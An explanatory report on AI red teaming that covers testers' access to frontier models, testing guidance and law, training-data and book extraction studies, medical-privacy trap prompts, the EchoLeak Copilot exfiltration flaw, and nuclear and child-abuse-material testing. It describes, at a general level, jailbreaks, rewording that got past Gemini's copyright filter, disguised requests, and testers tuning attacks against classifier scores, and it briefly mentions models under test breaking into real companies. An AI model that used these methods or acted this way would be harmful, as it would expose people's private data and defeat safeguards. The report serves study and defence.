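Ofcom's fictional service sets its own timetable, but outside testers of the most advanced models have to work to the developer's. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in 2026 that some testers were getting days to test before a release, down from weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send, so they can't make up for lost time by running more tests at once. Larger tests also need more computing, and some have become too expensive to build.

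External testers' access to models was already uneven in 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the British AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other entries below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which relies partly on companies' own survey answers.

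| Developer and model | Longest outside access before release | Limit on requests | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week | Not stated | Testers, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Testers, after company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped | Google staff write the report |
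| xAI, Grok 4 | Over five weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | None | Testers, once the model is out |

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. xAI gave its testers the longest access in the table, but that access is the hardest to check because xAI didn't name them.

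Some test material has become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that it was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, several times the labour cost of Ofcom's whole exercise. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

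Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, since a tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model.

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model come too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work itself, but the 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into real companies support the argument.

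Testers have tried to set terms for the arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisations, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

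Continuous assessment by two evaluators working 220 days a year would cost $352,000 at the day rate used above, about three times as much as the single exercise in Ofcom's example. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

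### Guidance from Ofcom, OWASP and Microsoft

Ofcom complained in 2024 that red teaming had no industry standard. Since then, several bodies have published guides. The most detailed recent one is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out in October from a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws. It divides an exercise into eight phases, which correspond roughly to Ofcom's four stages:

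| Ofcom | OWASP |
|---|---|
| Plan | Planning; reconnaissance; mapping the points an attacker could reach |
| Attack | Exploitation; persistence |
| Analyse | Impact assessment; reporting |
| Act | Remediation |

The persistence phase reflects the spread of agents since 2024. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers in this phase of the July draft check whether an attack can last beyond a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. Ofcom's fictional chatbot only produces text and images, so its testers had less need to check this.

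OWASP's draft method also covers the checks that Ofcom's fictional team left out. Its measures include the false-positive rate, which would show how often a filter blocks harmless requests. It has developers keep each successful attack and rerun it whenever they change the software.

Ofcom's ten good practices are aimed more at managers. They include recruiting a diverse team, sharing results widely, and giving riskier models a larger testing budget. The most useful is probably to decide before the test what rate of successful attacks would make the model unsafe, and to keep the option of cancelling the launch. A manager who sets the threshold after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to make it lenient. Companies sometimes hold back a product, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine, which creates synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

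Microsoft has concentrated on finding more testers. In July 2026, it announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part is a network of specialists who can join exercises that need a particular language, region or technical skill. The other funds 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study.

The two gifts whose size is public are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. At $800 a day, $25,000 would pay for 31 person-days, about a fifth of Ofcom's exercise. If all 18 laboratories received as much, the total would be $450,000, a little over 2% of what Microsoft paid in bug bounties that year. The gifts have no conditions,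 which is good for the researchers' independence but means Microsoft isn't buying any particular test.

### Legal duties to test

The strongest legal duty is in the European Union, where Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act doesn't specify how many people or days a test needs.

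The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that signs it agrees to give its testers enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Twenty business days is four weeks, which is longer than any outside tester had with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

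Signatories also agree to provide adequate computing and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must test their guardrails against jailbreaks, using attackers at least as skilled as the criminals they are worried about. They may not store or analyse outside testers' prompts and results without permission.

The Code requires independent outside testers as well as internal ones, with two exceptions. A developer can go without outside testers if its new model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer looked for qualified testers early on and found none. The second exception could become a loophole while qualified testers are scarce, although a developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

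"Appropriate" access is also open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, from sending the model prompts and reading its answers to examining its internal workings and retraining it. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss or overstate a dangerous ability, but takes more of the developer's staff time and makes any leak more damaging.

British law is less specific about testing. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. ISC2's *UK Software Security AI Codes of Practice* (2025) lists testing and evaluation as one of 13 principles. The Online Safety Act requires platforms like the one in Ofcom's example to assess the risk that their AI features pose to children and take proportionate steps to reduce it. In its 2024 paper, Ofcom did not recommend red teaming as a way to meet that duty, but said it might do so later.

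## Leaks of memorised text, patient details and company files

A privacy leak harms the person whose data is exposed, who may never have used the chatbot, whereas Ofcom's fictional team looked for answers that could harm the child reading them. The data can come from the model's training, from what a user types in, or from connected mailboxes and files.

The way to fix a leak depends on where the leaked information came from, so testers have to identify its source. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of chatbots that look things up in documents, counts a detail as a leak of training data only if it wasn't already in the documents, the prompt or the earlier conversation.

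### Text that ChatGPT had memorised

Researchers usually measure memorisation by extraction, which means prompting the model until it outputs text from its training data. They use this method because they can't search a model's parameters for a memorised sentence.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of finding text that a model has memorised. A researcher who has the training data can give the model the start of a passage and check whether the model continues it word for word. An attacker usually has to extract passages without the training data. On GPT-Neo, whose training data is public, the attacker's method recovered about 35% of the passages that the researcher's method had shown to be memorised.

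OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team checked whether outputs were copies by searching for them in a nine-terabyte dataset built from four public collections of training text. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 50 of them make about 37 words. To choose that length, the team looked for accidental overlaps in news articles written after one of the largest collections was compiled. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

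Under a known attack, only 0.02% of the output from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, belonged to passages copied from its training data, compared with about 0.85% for a related model with less chat training. The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text about 150 times as often.

Researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, at about two cents each. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, a Bitcoin address and the contact details of dozens of people. The $200 excludes the cost of checking the passages, which required a 45-terabyte search index. Building the index and running the searches for all the paper's experiments took three weeks on a large rented computer.

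The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found that 16.9% contained details that also appeared in the nine-terabyte dataset. When an output seemed to contain personal details, they were genuine 85.8% of the time, whereas most of the phone numbers that DeepMind's chatbot gave out in 2022 were not in its training data. The 16.9% includes some fairly harmless items, such as web addresses and social media handles. The outputs were also produced under attack, so an ordinary user would have seen far fewer personal details.

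The study undercounts in other respects. The researchers found 150 of 494 outputs by searching the web by hand, while the automatic search had found only 70. ChatGPT also produced over 93% of the memorised passages only once, which suggests that many more were never extracted. A statistical estimate based on how often passages repeated put the total at 1.5 million or more memorised 50-token sequences. The researchers thought the true figure might be in the hundreds of millions, but that assumes ChatGPT behaves like a much smaller open model.

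In the experiment most useful to red teams, the researchers then gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, each without its last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the sister model completed 75%. Since ChatGPT had produced every one of these passages under attack, chat training had apparently hidden the text without removing it.

A red team running this standard test on the finished chatbot would have reported almost no memorisation, even though Nasr and colleagues call it the least private model they studied. This is a strong argument for also giving outside testers an earlier version of the model, which the EU's Code of Practice asks for only where "appropriate".

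### Whole books and old email addresses

The trick that worked on ChatGPT didn't work on the other commercial models the team tried, but later models have memorised a lot too. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get 13 books out of four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and kept asking. Only near-exact passages of at least 100 words counted. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

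| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after any jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and report single runs, mostly the best ones. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue it.

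Guardrails blocked some output, but not reliably. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had earlier refused. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some of Gemini's answers until the researchers changed their settings and wording.

These results matter in copyright cases. As of January 2026, judges in two American cases had found that training on books can be fair use, and noted in both that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. A German court had ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that decision was under appeal.

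The four models are now old. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, August 2026) tested newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, and looked for personal details instead of books. It asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people who appear in the Enron emails, which a US regulator made public while investigating the energy company.

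A model can guess many work email addresses correctly, since companies often build them from first and last names. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines how many reported leaks are responses to cues in the prompt, such as these names. To avoid counting guesses as leaks, Zhang and Mireshghallah dropped every address that followed a common pattern. They also invented 100 employees with made-up addresses, so that any "leak" of those would expose a flaw in the test.

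DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of the 200 real email addresses when given several tries at each person. After further training on about a thousand factual questions that contained no email addresses or other personal details, it produced 74. Two other models also leaked more after the same training. None of the invented addresses appeared in the outputs, and DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.78%.

A company that customises a model with harmless material could therefore make it leak more about strangers, and the usual checks on ability and refusals wouldn't reveal the increase. It's unclear how common this is, because the study covers only one kind of detail from one famous set of emails.

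### How long a match has to be

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported an even larger effect, with commercial models reproducing up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training. Cooper (2026) argues that these figures are invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

The disputed score counts any match of five words or more, and many phrases that short appear in unrelated texts. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, about half as long as the passages they described, so a model could assemble some matches from words in the prompt. The researchers made 100 attempts at each passage and pooled the matches, which by Cooper's count meant generating more than 24,000 books' worth of text. They didn't run the same test on books published after the models' training. As a partial check, they trained GPT-4o on synthetic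 stories. It still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although they described the experiment as showing "near-zero extraction".

Cooper has a stake in this, having co-written both the ChatGPT study and the book study, which used the longer thresholds. But the criticism of short matches holds up when tested. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages it hadn't seen. It reproduced the next 10 tokens about 24% as often for the unseen passages as for the seen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was just predictable writing.

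Cooper accepts that the longest passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. The claim that further training can bring back memorised text therefore still holds, but the claim about nearly whole books doesn't.

Cooper also complains that the paper gives no costs, and estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. That weakens the idea that people would use the method to avoid buying a book. The cost is less reassuring about privacy, because an attacker may have no cheaper way to get a stranger's unlisted phone number. A phone number is also far shorter than 37 words, so the length rule that works for books would miss it. For short details, invented decoys like those in the Enron test are a better check.

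### Patient details in a request

A model can also mishandle private data that a user gives it. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) wrote 81 requests that a health worker might make without noticing the privacy problem. They based the requests on common violations, such as misdirected emails, social media posts and messages that share more of a record than the recipient needs. A model that complied would break American or European privacy rules (HIPAA or GDPR).

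The team tested 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two DeepSeek models and two models specialised in medicine. They failed 86% of the time on average when asked directly. Adding an instruction to follow all privacy rules, including HIPAA and GDPR, reduced this to 67%. The instruction was worth adding because it costs almost nothing, but it prevented fewer than a quarter of the failures.

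The researchers then disguised the requests in four ways, such as giving a kind motive or adding unrelated instructions, and the failure rate rose to about 91%. The most effective single disguise was a superficial reminder about confidentiality, which worked 49.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best under the combined disguises but still failed on 73% of the traps, while DeepSeek-R1 failed on all of them.

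Comparing 67% with 91% understates the effect of the disguises, because the team tried them only on models that had failed less than 80% of the time with the privacy instruction. The five excluded models had each failed more than 90% of the time. The other ten must therefore have averaged between 50% and 55% before the disguises, so their guardrails had been more effective than the overall average suggests, and the disguises removed most of that protection.

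GPT-4o judged the answers, wrote the disguises and was also one of the models tested, which could bias the results. Its judging seems sound, though. Its verdicts matched those of two physicians on 186 of the 200 answers they reviewed, and largely matched those of a judge built on Anthropic's Claude.

The practical significance of these failures is less certain. The person making the request often has the patient's details already, and the harm comes when they send or post what the model wrote. Writing the message without a warning does nothing to prevent that breach, but it is different from disclosing a record to someone who had no access to it. The test also included no legitimate requests for comparison, so it couldn't detect whether models refuse those too.

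The privacy test cost about $5 in model fees, or six cents per trap. In the study's other tests, checking whether models stick to correct answers when a question changes cost $8 to $12, testing for bias cost $10, and testing for false medical claims cost $10 to $15. A hospital could repeat all four tests after every model update for about $40 each time, not counting physicians' pay. At the $800 a day used for Ofcom's example, one day of a specialist's time would cost as much as 160 runs of the privacy test.

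### EchoLeak and the files within Copilot's reach

The patient test used details in the request itself, but an assistant connected to a company's systems can reach much more data. According to Windows Central, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's work data.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported a flaw in Copilot that could have let an attacker extract sensitive information from a user's connected Microsoft 365 services without the user clicking on anything. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The connected services include email and stored documents, so the possible loss depended on the victim's job. An attacker might have obtained salaries and medical notes from someone in personnel,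 or clients' contracts from a lawyer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, according to Information Security Buzz. The public vulnerability record at GCVE lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, which runs on Microsoft's own servers, so the fix protected every customer without anyone having to install an update. Microsoft and Aim Security made the flaw public in June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, though outsiders have little way to check.

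Aim Security's silence gave Microsoft time to finish the repair, but companies used Copilot for about five months without knowing it had a critical flaw. Staying silent was probably the right choice, since disclosure would have greatly helped criminals and customers could have done little except switch Copilot off.

### Limiting what a test exposes

Testers who extract private data then hold it themselves, and they can make the leak worse by publishing the data or storing it carelessly.

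The simplest precaution is to publish less. Ahmed and colleagues released long outputs for only two books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both out of copyright. Testers can also redact transcripts, replacing a real number with a label such as "patient's phone number", which preserves the finding. But automatic redaction isn't enough by itself. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stripping names, addresses and identity numbers from training records can reduce leaks without eliminating them. A rare illness and the name of a village may still identify someone.

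Keeping test output for only a short time also helps, but testers can't delete everything immediately. Matching ChatGPT's output against the web took weeks, and a developer may ask for the original transcript to reproduce a flaw. A sensible rule would be to delete the raw text once someone has confirmed the finding and the developer has what it needs, then keep only counts and redacted examples.

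Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the ChatGPT attack on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. Ahmed and colleagues gave the four developers the same notice, and published even though their method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. A deadline puts pressure on a developer, but memorised text is harder to repair than a flaw like EchoLeak.

Using invented data from the start avoids most of these problems. A developer can plant fake records, called canaries, in the training data, train the model, and then try to extract them. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to write unusual but believable emails, then mixed 3,000 of them into the Enron emails they used to train Google's Gemma 3. They kept another 3,000 out of training for comparison, because a model can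 sometimes guess the end of an email it has never seen. Staff can read the fake emails freely and repeat one many times in the training data to see how repetition affects extraction. Doing this with a real person's email would make that person's data easier to extract.

Tests with planted data may understate real leaks, and how much this matters depends on how the data leaks. It hardly matters for a connected assistant, because if an attacker can get a fake contract out of a test mailbox, a real contract with the same permissions is also at risk. Invented patients also work reasonably well for testing whether a model spots an improper request, although real medical notes are longer and messier.

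The objection is much stronger for memorised text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in planted text, including invented biographies and real court cases, which they inserted up to 256 times. What a model memorised depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the training data. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. A test with a fake address planted once therefore gives little evidence of whether a model has memorised a real address that appears on 200 web pages.

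The style of the planted record, or canary, also matters. Some companies train a model on private records but release only artificial text that it has written. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that this text can still reveal information about the real records. It also found that odd-looking canaries work well for testing a model but fall short for testing its artificial text, where more ordinary-looking canaries did better.

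Testers can correct for much of this by planting records at several levels of repetition and in more than one style. Planted records can also overstate the average person's risk. Mitchell and colleagues designed their emails to be easy to memorise, and these gave stronger signs of leakage than earlier designs. A test with such records comes closer to measuring the worst case, which is usually what a developer should want to know before a release.

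Planting only works before training, though, and only the developer can do it. Outsiders testing a finished model have to look for real text it may have memorised, preferably text that is already public. Using public text can still harm the people in it. The employees in the Enron emails never agreed to the emails' release, so Zhang and Mireshghallah published only totals and withheld their list of 200 people and the models they had made more likely to leak.

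## Testing for nuclear secrets and child abuse material

Testers looking for leaks of personal data can often plant invented records instead of real ones. Invented data helps much less when they want to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon or produce child sexual abuse material. A tester who can't tell whether a weapon design would work learns little from it, and the people who can tell have to keep that knowledge secret. In Britain, an image of child abuse is illegal even if a computer generated all of it.

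A company testing its model for nuclear secrets can get answers but can't judge them. If it tests for child abuse images, it may commit a crime by producing them, though it could usually judge the results at a glance.

### How officials tested Claude without sharing secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two organisations worked together despite the secrecy rules.

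Officials couldn't simply mark Claude's answers and send them back, because telling a company which answers about weapon design are right reveals part of the secret. The marked transcripts could be as sensitive as the secret itself.

NNSA staff instead did the red teaming themselves, in a secure environment, for about a year. They used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see which conversations to look for without learning the nuclear secrets.

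Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic needed conversations with known labels, but it also had to protect its users' data, so it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two organisations repeated the process.

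The classifier recognises worrying conversations but does not measure whether Claude's answers were correct. Anthropic published the classifier's results without saying how often NNSA staff had obtained dangerous information from Claude, so outsiders know very little about the danger the classifier guards against.

Anthropic didn't publish the cost either, or say how many NNSA staff took part. Money may not be the main constraint, since a company can't hire people with current access to weapons secrets and have them share what they know.

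### What the classifier's 96% accuracy means

When Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96% accurate in testing. According to Anthropic, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were 300, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

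Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to support that. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80.

As with DeepMind's classifier of offensive replies, a low error rate can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of every 100,000 people who discuss nuclear topics with Claude had a dangerous purpose, the nuclear classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

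Anthropic did find false alarms once it began running the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The false alarms are less serious because the classifier is one part of a monitoring system, and a flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal or a closed account.

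The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence because the testers couldn't have adjusted their prompts to suit it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of these prompts the classifier caught or missed, and it describes them as deliberately concerning, which may make them easier to spot than a spy's questions. It also doesn't say whether the 94.8% came from fresh prompts or from ones already used to adjust the classifier. The published results show that the classifier can separate fairly clear examples, but not how well it would do against someone trying to avoid it.

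### Indirect tests for child abuse material

Secrecy rules allow officials with the right clearance to run the full test, but British law on child sexual abuse material has been more restrictive. Ofcom notes that it also bans attempts to make the material, so a red team could be at legal risk even if the model refused every request. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such images removed from the internet, adds in its response to the government's plan to change the law that testers could commit an offence by producing one inadvertently (IWF, 2025).

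Thorn, an American non-profit that makes child-safety technology, suggests an indirect test. Testers check whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children, and they keep the two checks separate so that the content stays legal. If the model can do both, they infer that it could also produce abuse material.

The indirect test is most useful for a developer that wants its model to lack one of the two abilities. For example, the developer might remove pornography from the training data and then check that the model can no longer produce it.

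Developers learn very little about a model's guardrails from the indirect test if the model has both abilities. Suppose two image generators can each depict children and produce adult pornography. One has a filter that blocks nearly every attempt to combine them, and the other has no filter. Both fail the indirect test in the same way, although the one without a filter is far more dangerous. If its developer adds a filter, the test can't show whether the filter works. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) gives this as a reason to change the law, since developers can't find out when their safeguards fail or confirm that a repair has worked.

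A good result can also go out of date. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who further train ordinary image models on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. A model that lacked one of the abilities at release may gain it through this training. This mainly affects models that people can download, and direct testing of the original version wouldn't solve it either.

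AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the indirect methods "imperfect", which seems fair. They are still worth using while direct tests remain illegal, as long as nobody presents a pass as proof that the filters work.

### How far British law has changed

The British government announced on November 12, 2025 that it would let approved organisations test models directly. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

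The announcement emphasised that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report refers to a web page, which may contain many images. The number of AI-generated images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but more of them were in the most severe category. Videos later became the bigger concern. The government's factsheet counts 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and its percentage increase implies about 13 the year before.

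By December 2026, the plan was law in outline but probably not yet usable:

| Step | Position |
|---|---|
| Government proposes a defence for authorised testers | November 12, 2025 |
| The bill becomes an Act | April 29, 2026 |
| Ministers gain the power to create the defence | June 29, 2026 |
| Parliament approves the detailed regulations | No published regulations found by early December 2026 |
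| Ministers authorise the first testers | Has to wait for the regulations |

The April date comes from the UK government's collection of documents on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the June date comes from section 111 of the Act. That section allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but it doesn't authorise anyone directly. Until the regulations are in place, a company that produces an abuse image during a test still risks prosecution.

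The regulations can cover investigating whether someone has built or adapted a tool to create illegal material, and testing whether an ordinary tool could create it. The defence can also apply to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and written guides to abusing children. Because it can cover written guides, it could matter to developers of text chatbots too.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. Parliament has to approve the regulations but won't vote on who becomes a tester. The government argues in its memorandum that ministers need to be able to change authorisations quickly. That is reasonable, but it makes the published conditions more important.

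One scheme will cover the whole United Kingdom. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records the UK government's concern that separate Scottish powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards, leaving testers unsure of the law. The Scottish committee replied that the two parliaments could stay consistent by passing coordinated rules, but it accepted the power in principle.

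The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still lists this offence as not in force. According to the government's factsheet, a model that an offender has adapted for this purpose isn't yet illegal in itself, but a researcher who ran one to see what it produced would risk prosecution for the images. Once the offence applies, researchers may need the testing defence to hold such a model at all. The Act provides separate defences for Ofcom, the intelligence agencies, and people acting to prevent or investigate crime.

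Authorised testing will be voluntary. The children's charity NSPCC wants it to be mandatory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about a legal requirement in January 2026. He replied on February 2 that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A duty to test would be hard to enforce before anyone can test lawfully. It would also need enough testers, and AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. A small company making an image app may have to pay one of them or keep using indirect tests.

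In the United States, federal law also bans producing or knowingly possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that look just like photographs of a real child. The law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This defence might help someone who came across an image by accident, but it doesn't cover producing one. As of 2025, federal law had no general exemption for safety testing.

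A British authorisation wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution in America. An international developer might therefore have to run the tests and store the results entirely in Britain, even if the engineers who could fix the model work in California.

### Who keeps the results

A red team that gets a model to produce nuclear secrets or child abuse material has to handle the prompt differently from the model's answer. The developer usually needs the prompt to fix the model. It seldom needs a copy of an abuse image, and most of its staff aren't allowed to see the full details of a nuclear answer.

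The NNSA's arrangement is a useful model for sharing test findings without sharing the sensitive material itself. Officials ran the attacks in their own secure environment and shared indicators, example prompts and verdicts on artificial tests. Similarly, an organisation that already handles abuse images lawfully could run the test, keep the output, and tell the developer which version failed, under what settings and on what type of request. Ofcom notes that hotlines and reporting bodies may need to process this material in their ordinary work, with "watertight security controls" and legal oversight.

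Redaction is easier for images than for nuclear text. A tester can delete an image and keep a record of the request type, the model's settings and the verdict. Blacking out the sensitive sentence in an answer about nuclear weapons may show an informed reader which part was correct. Withholding the whole answer and publishing a count is safer.

Deleting images quickly also means that nobody can check afterwards how they were classified. If a classifier mistakes a picture of an adult for one of a child, the attack success rate will be too high. Having a second authorised person check a sample before deletion would catch many such errors, but it would also expose that person to distressing material, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

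Not every tester needs to see the results at full size, or at all. When Snap and HackerOne tested Snapchat's AI features for flaws, they used a filter that blurred explicit images until a tester chose to reveal them. Blurring protects the viewer, but illegal images are still illegal to possess.

A trustworthy organisation may still hire a temporary contractor who isn't trustworthy. Section 111 doesn't set out background checks for individual staff or specify whether an authorised company may subcontract the work. The regulations could settle both points. A sensible minimum would be a named list of people with access, checks before they join, a log of each file they open, and no copies on their own computers. Ministers have said that an expert group will help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

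The defence covers only work done in connection with testing, so a tester who took images home could presumably still be sent to prison for the underlying offences. The proposed fine for breaking the conditions is a lighter penalty for lesser failures, such as poor record-keeping.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Ofcom advises companies to share red-teaming results as widely as possible and to document their methods so that others can repeat the work. No company can fully follow that advice when testing for nuclear secrets or child abuse material. However, Ofcom found that developers often keep their findings to themselves even on less sensitive subjects. A company could also use secrecy rules to hide an ordinary embarrassing failure.

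The nuclear classifier shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a result. The NNSA confirmed the labels, which makes the results more credible than Anthropic's own claims would be. But the NNSA also helped build the classifier, so it was partly checking its own work. It would be a stronger test if officials or national laboratory staff who didn't help build the classifier tried it on new prompts that Anthropic hadn't seen.

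Governments already have some of the access they would need. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which they used to refine their attacks. The company and the testers were in daily contact during critical phases. This access makes a test more demanding than one in which attackers see only the final answer, but the public still has to trust the testers' summary.

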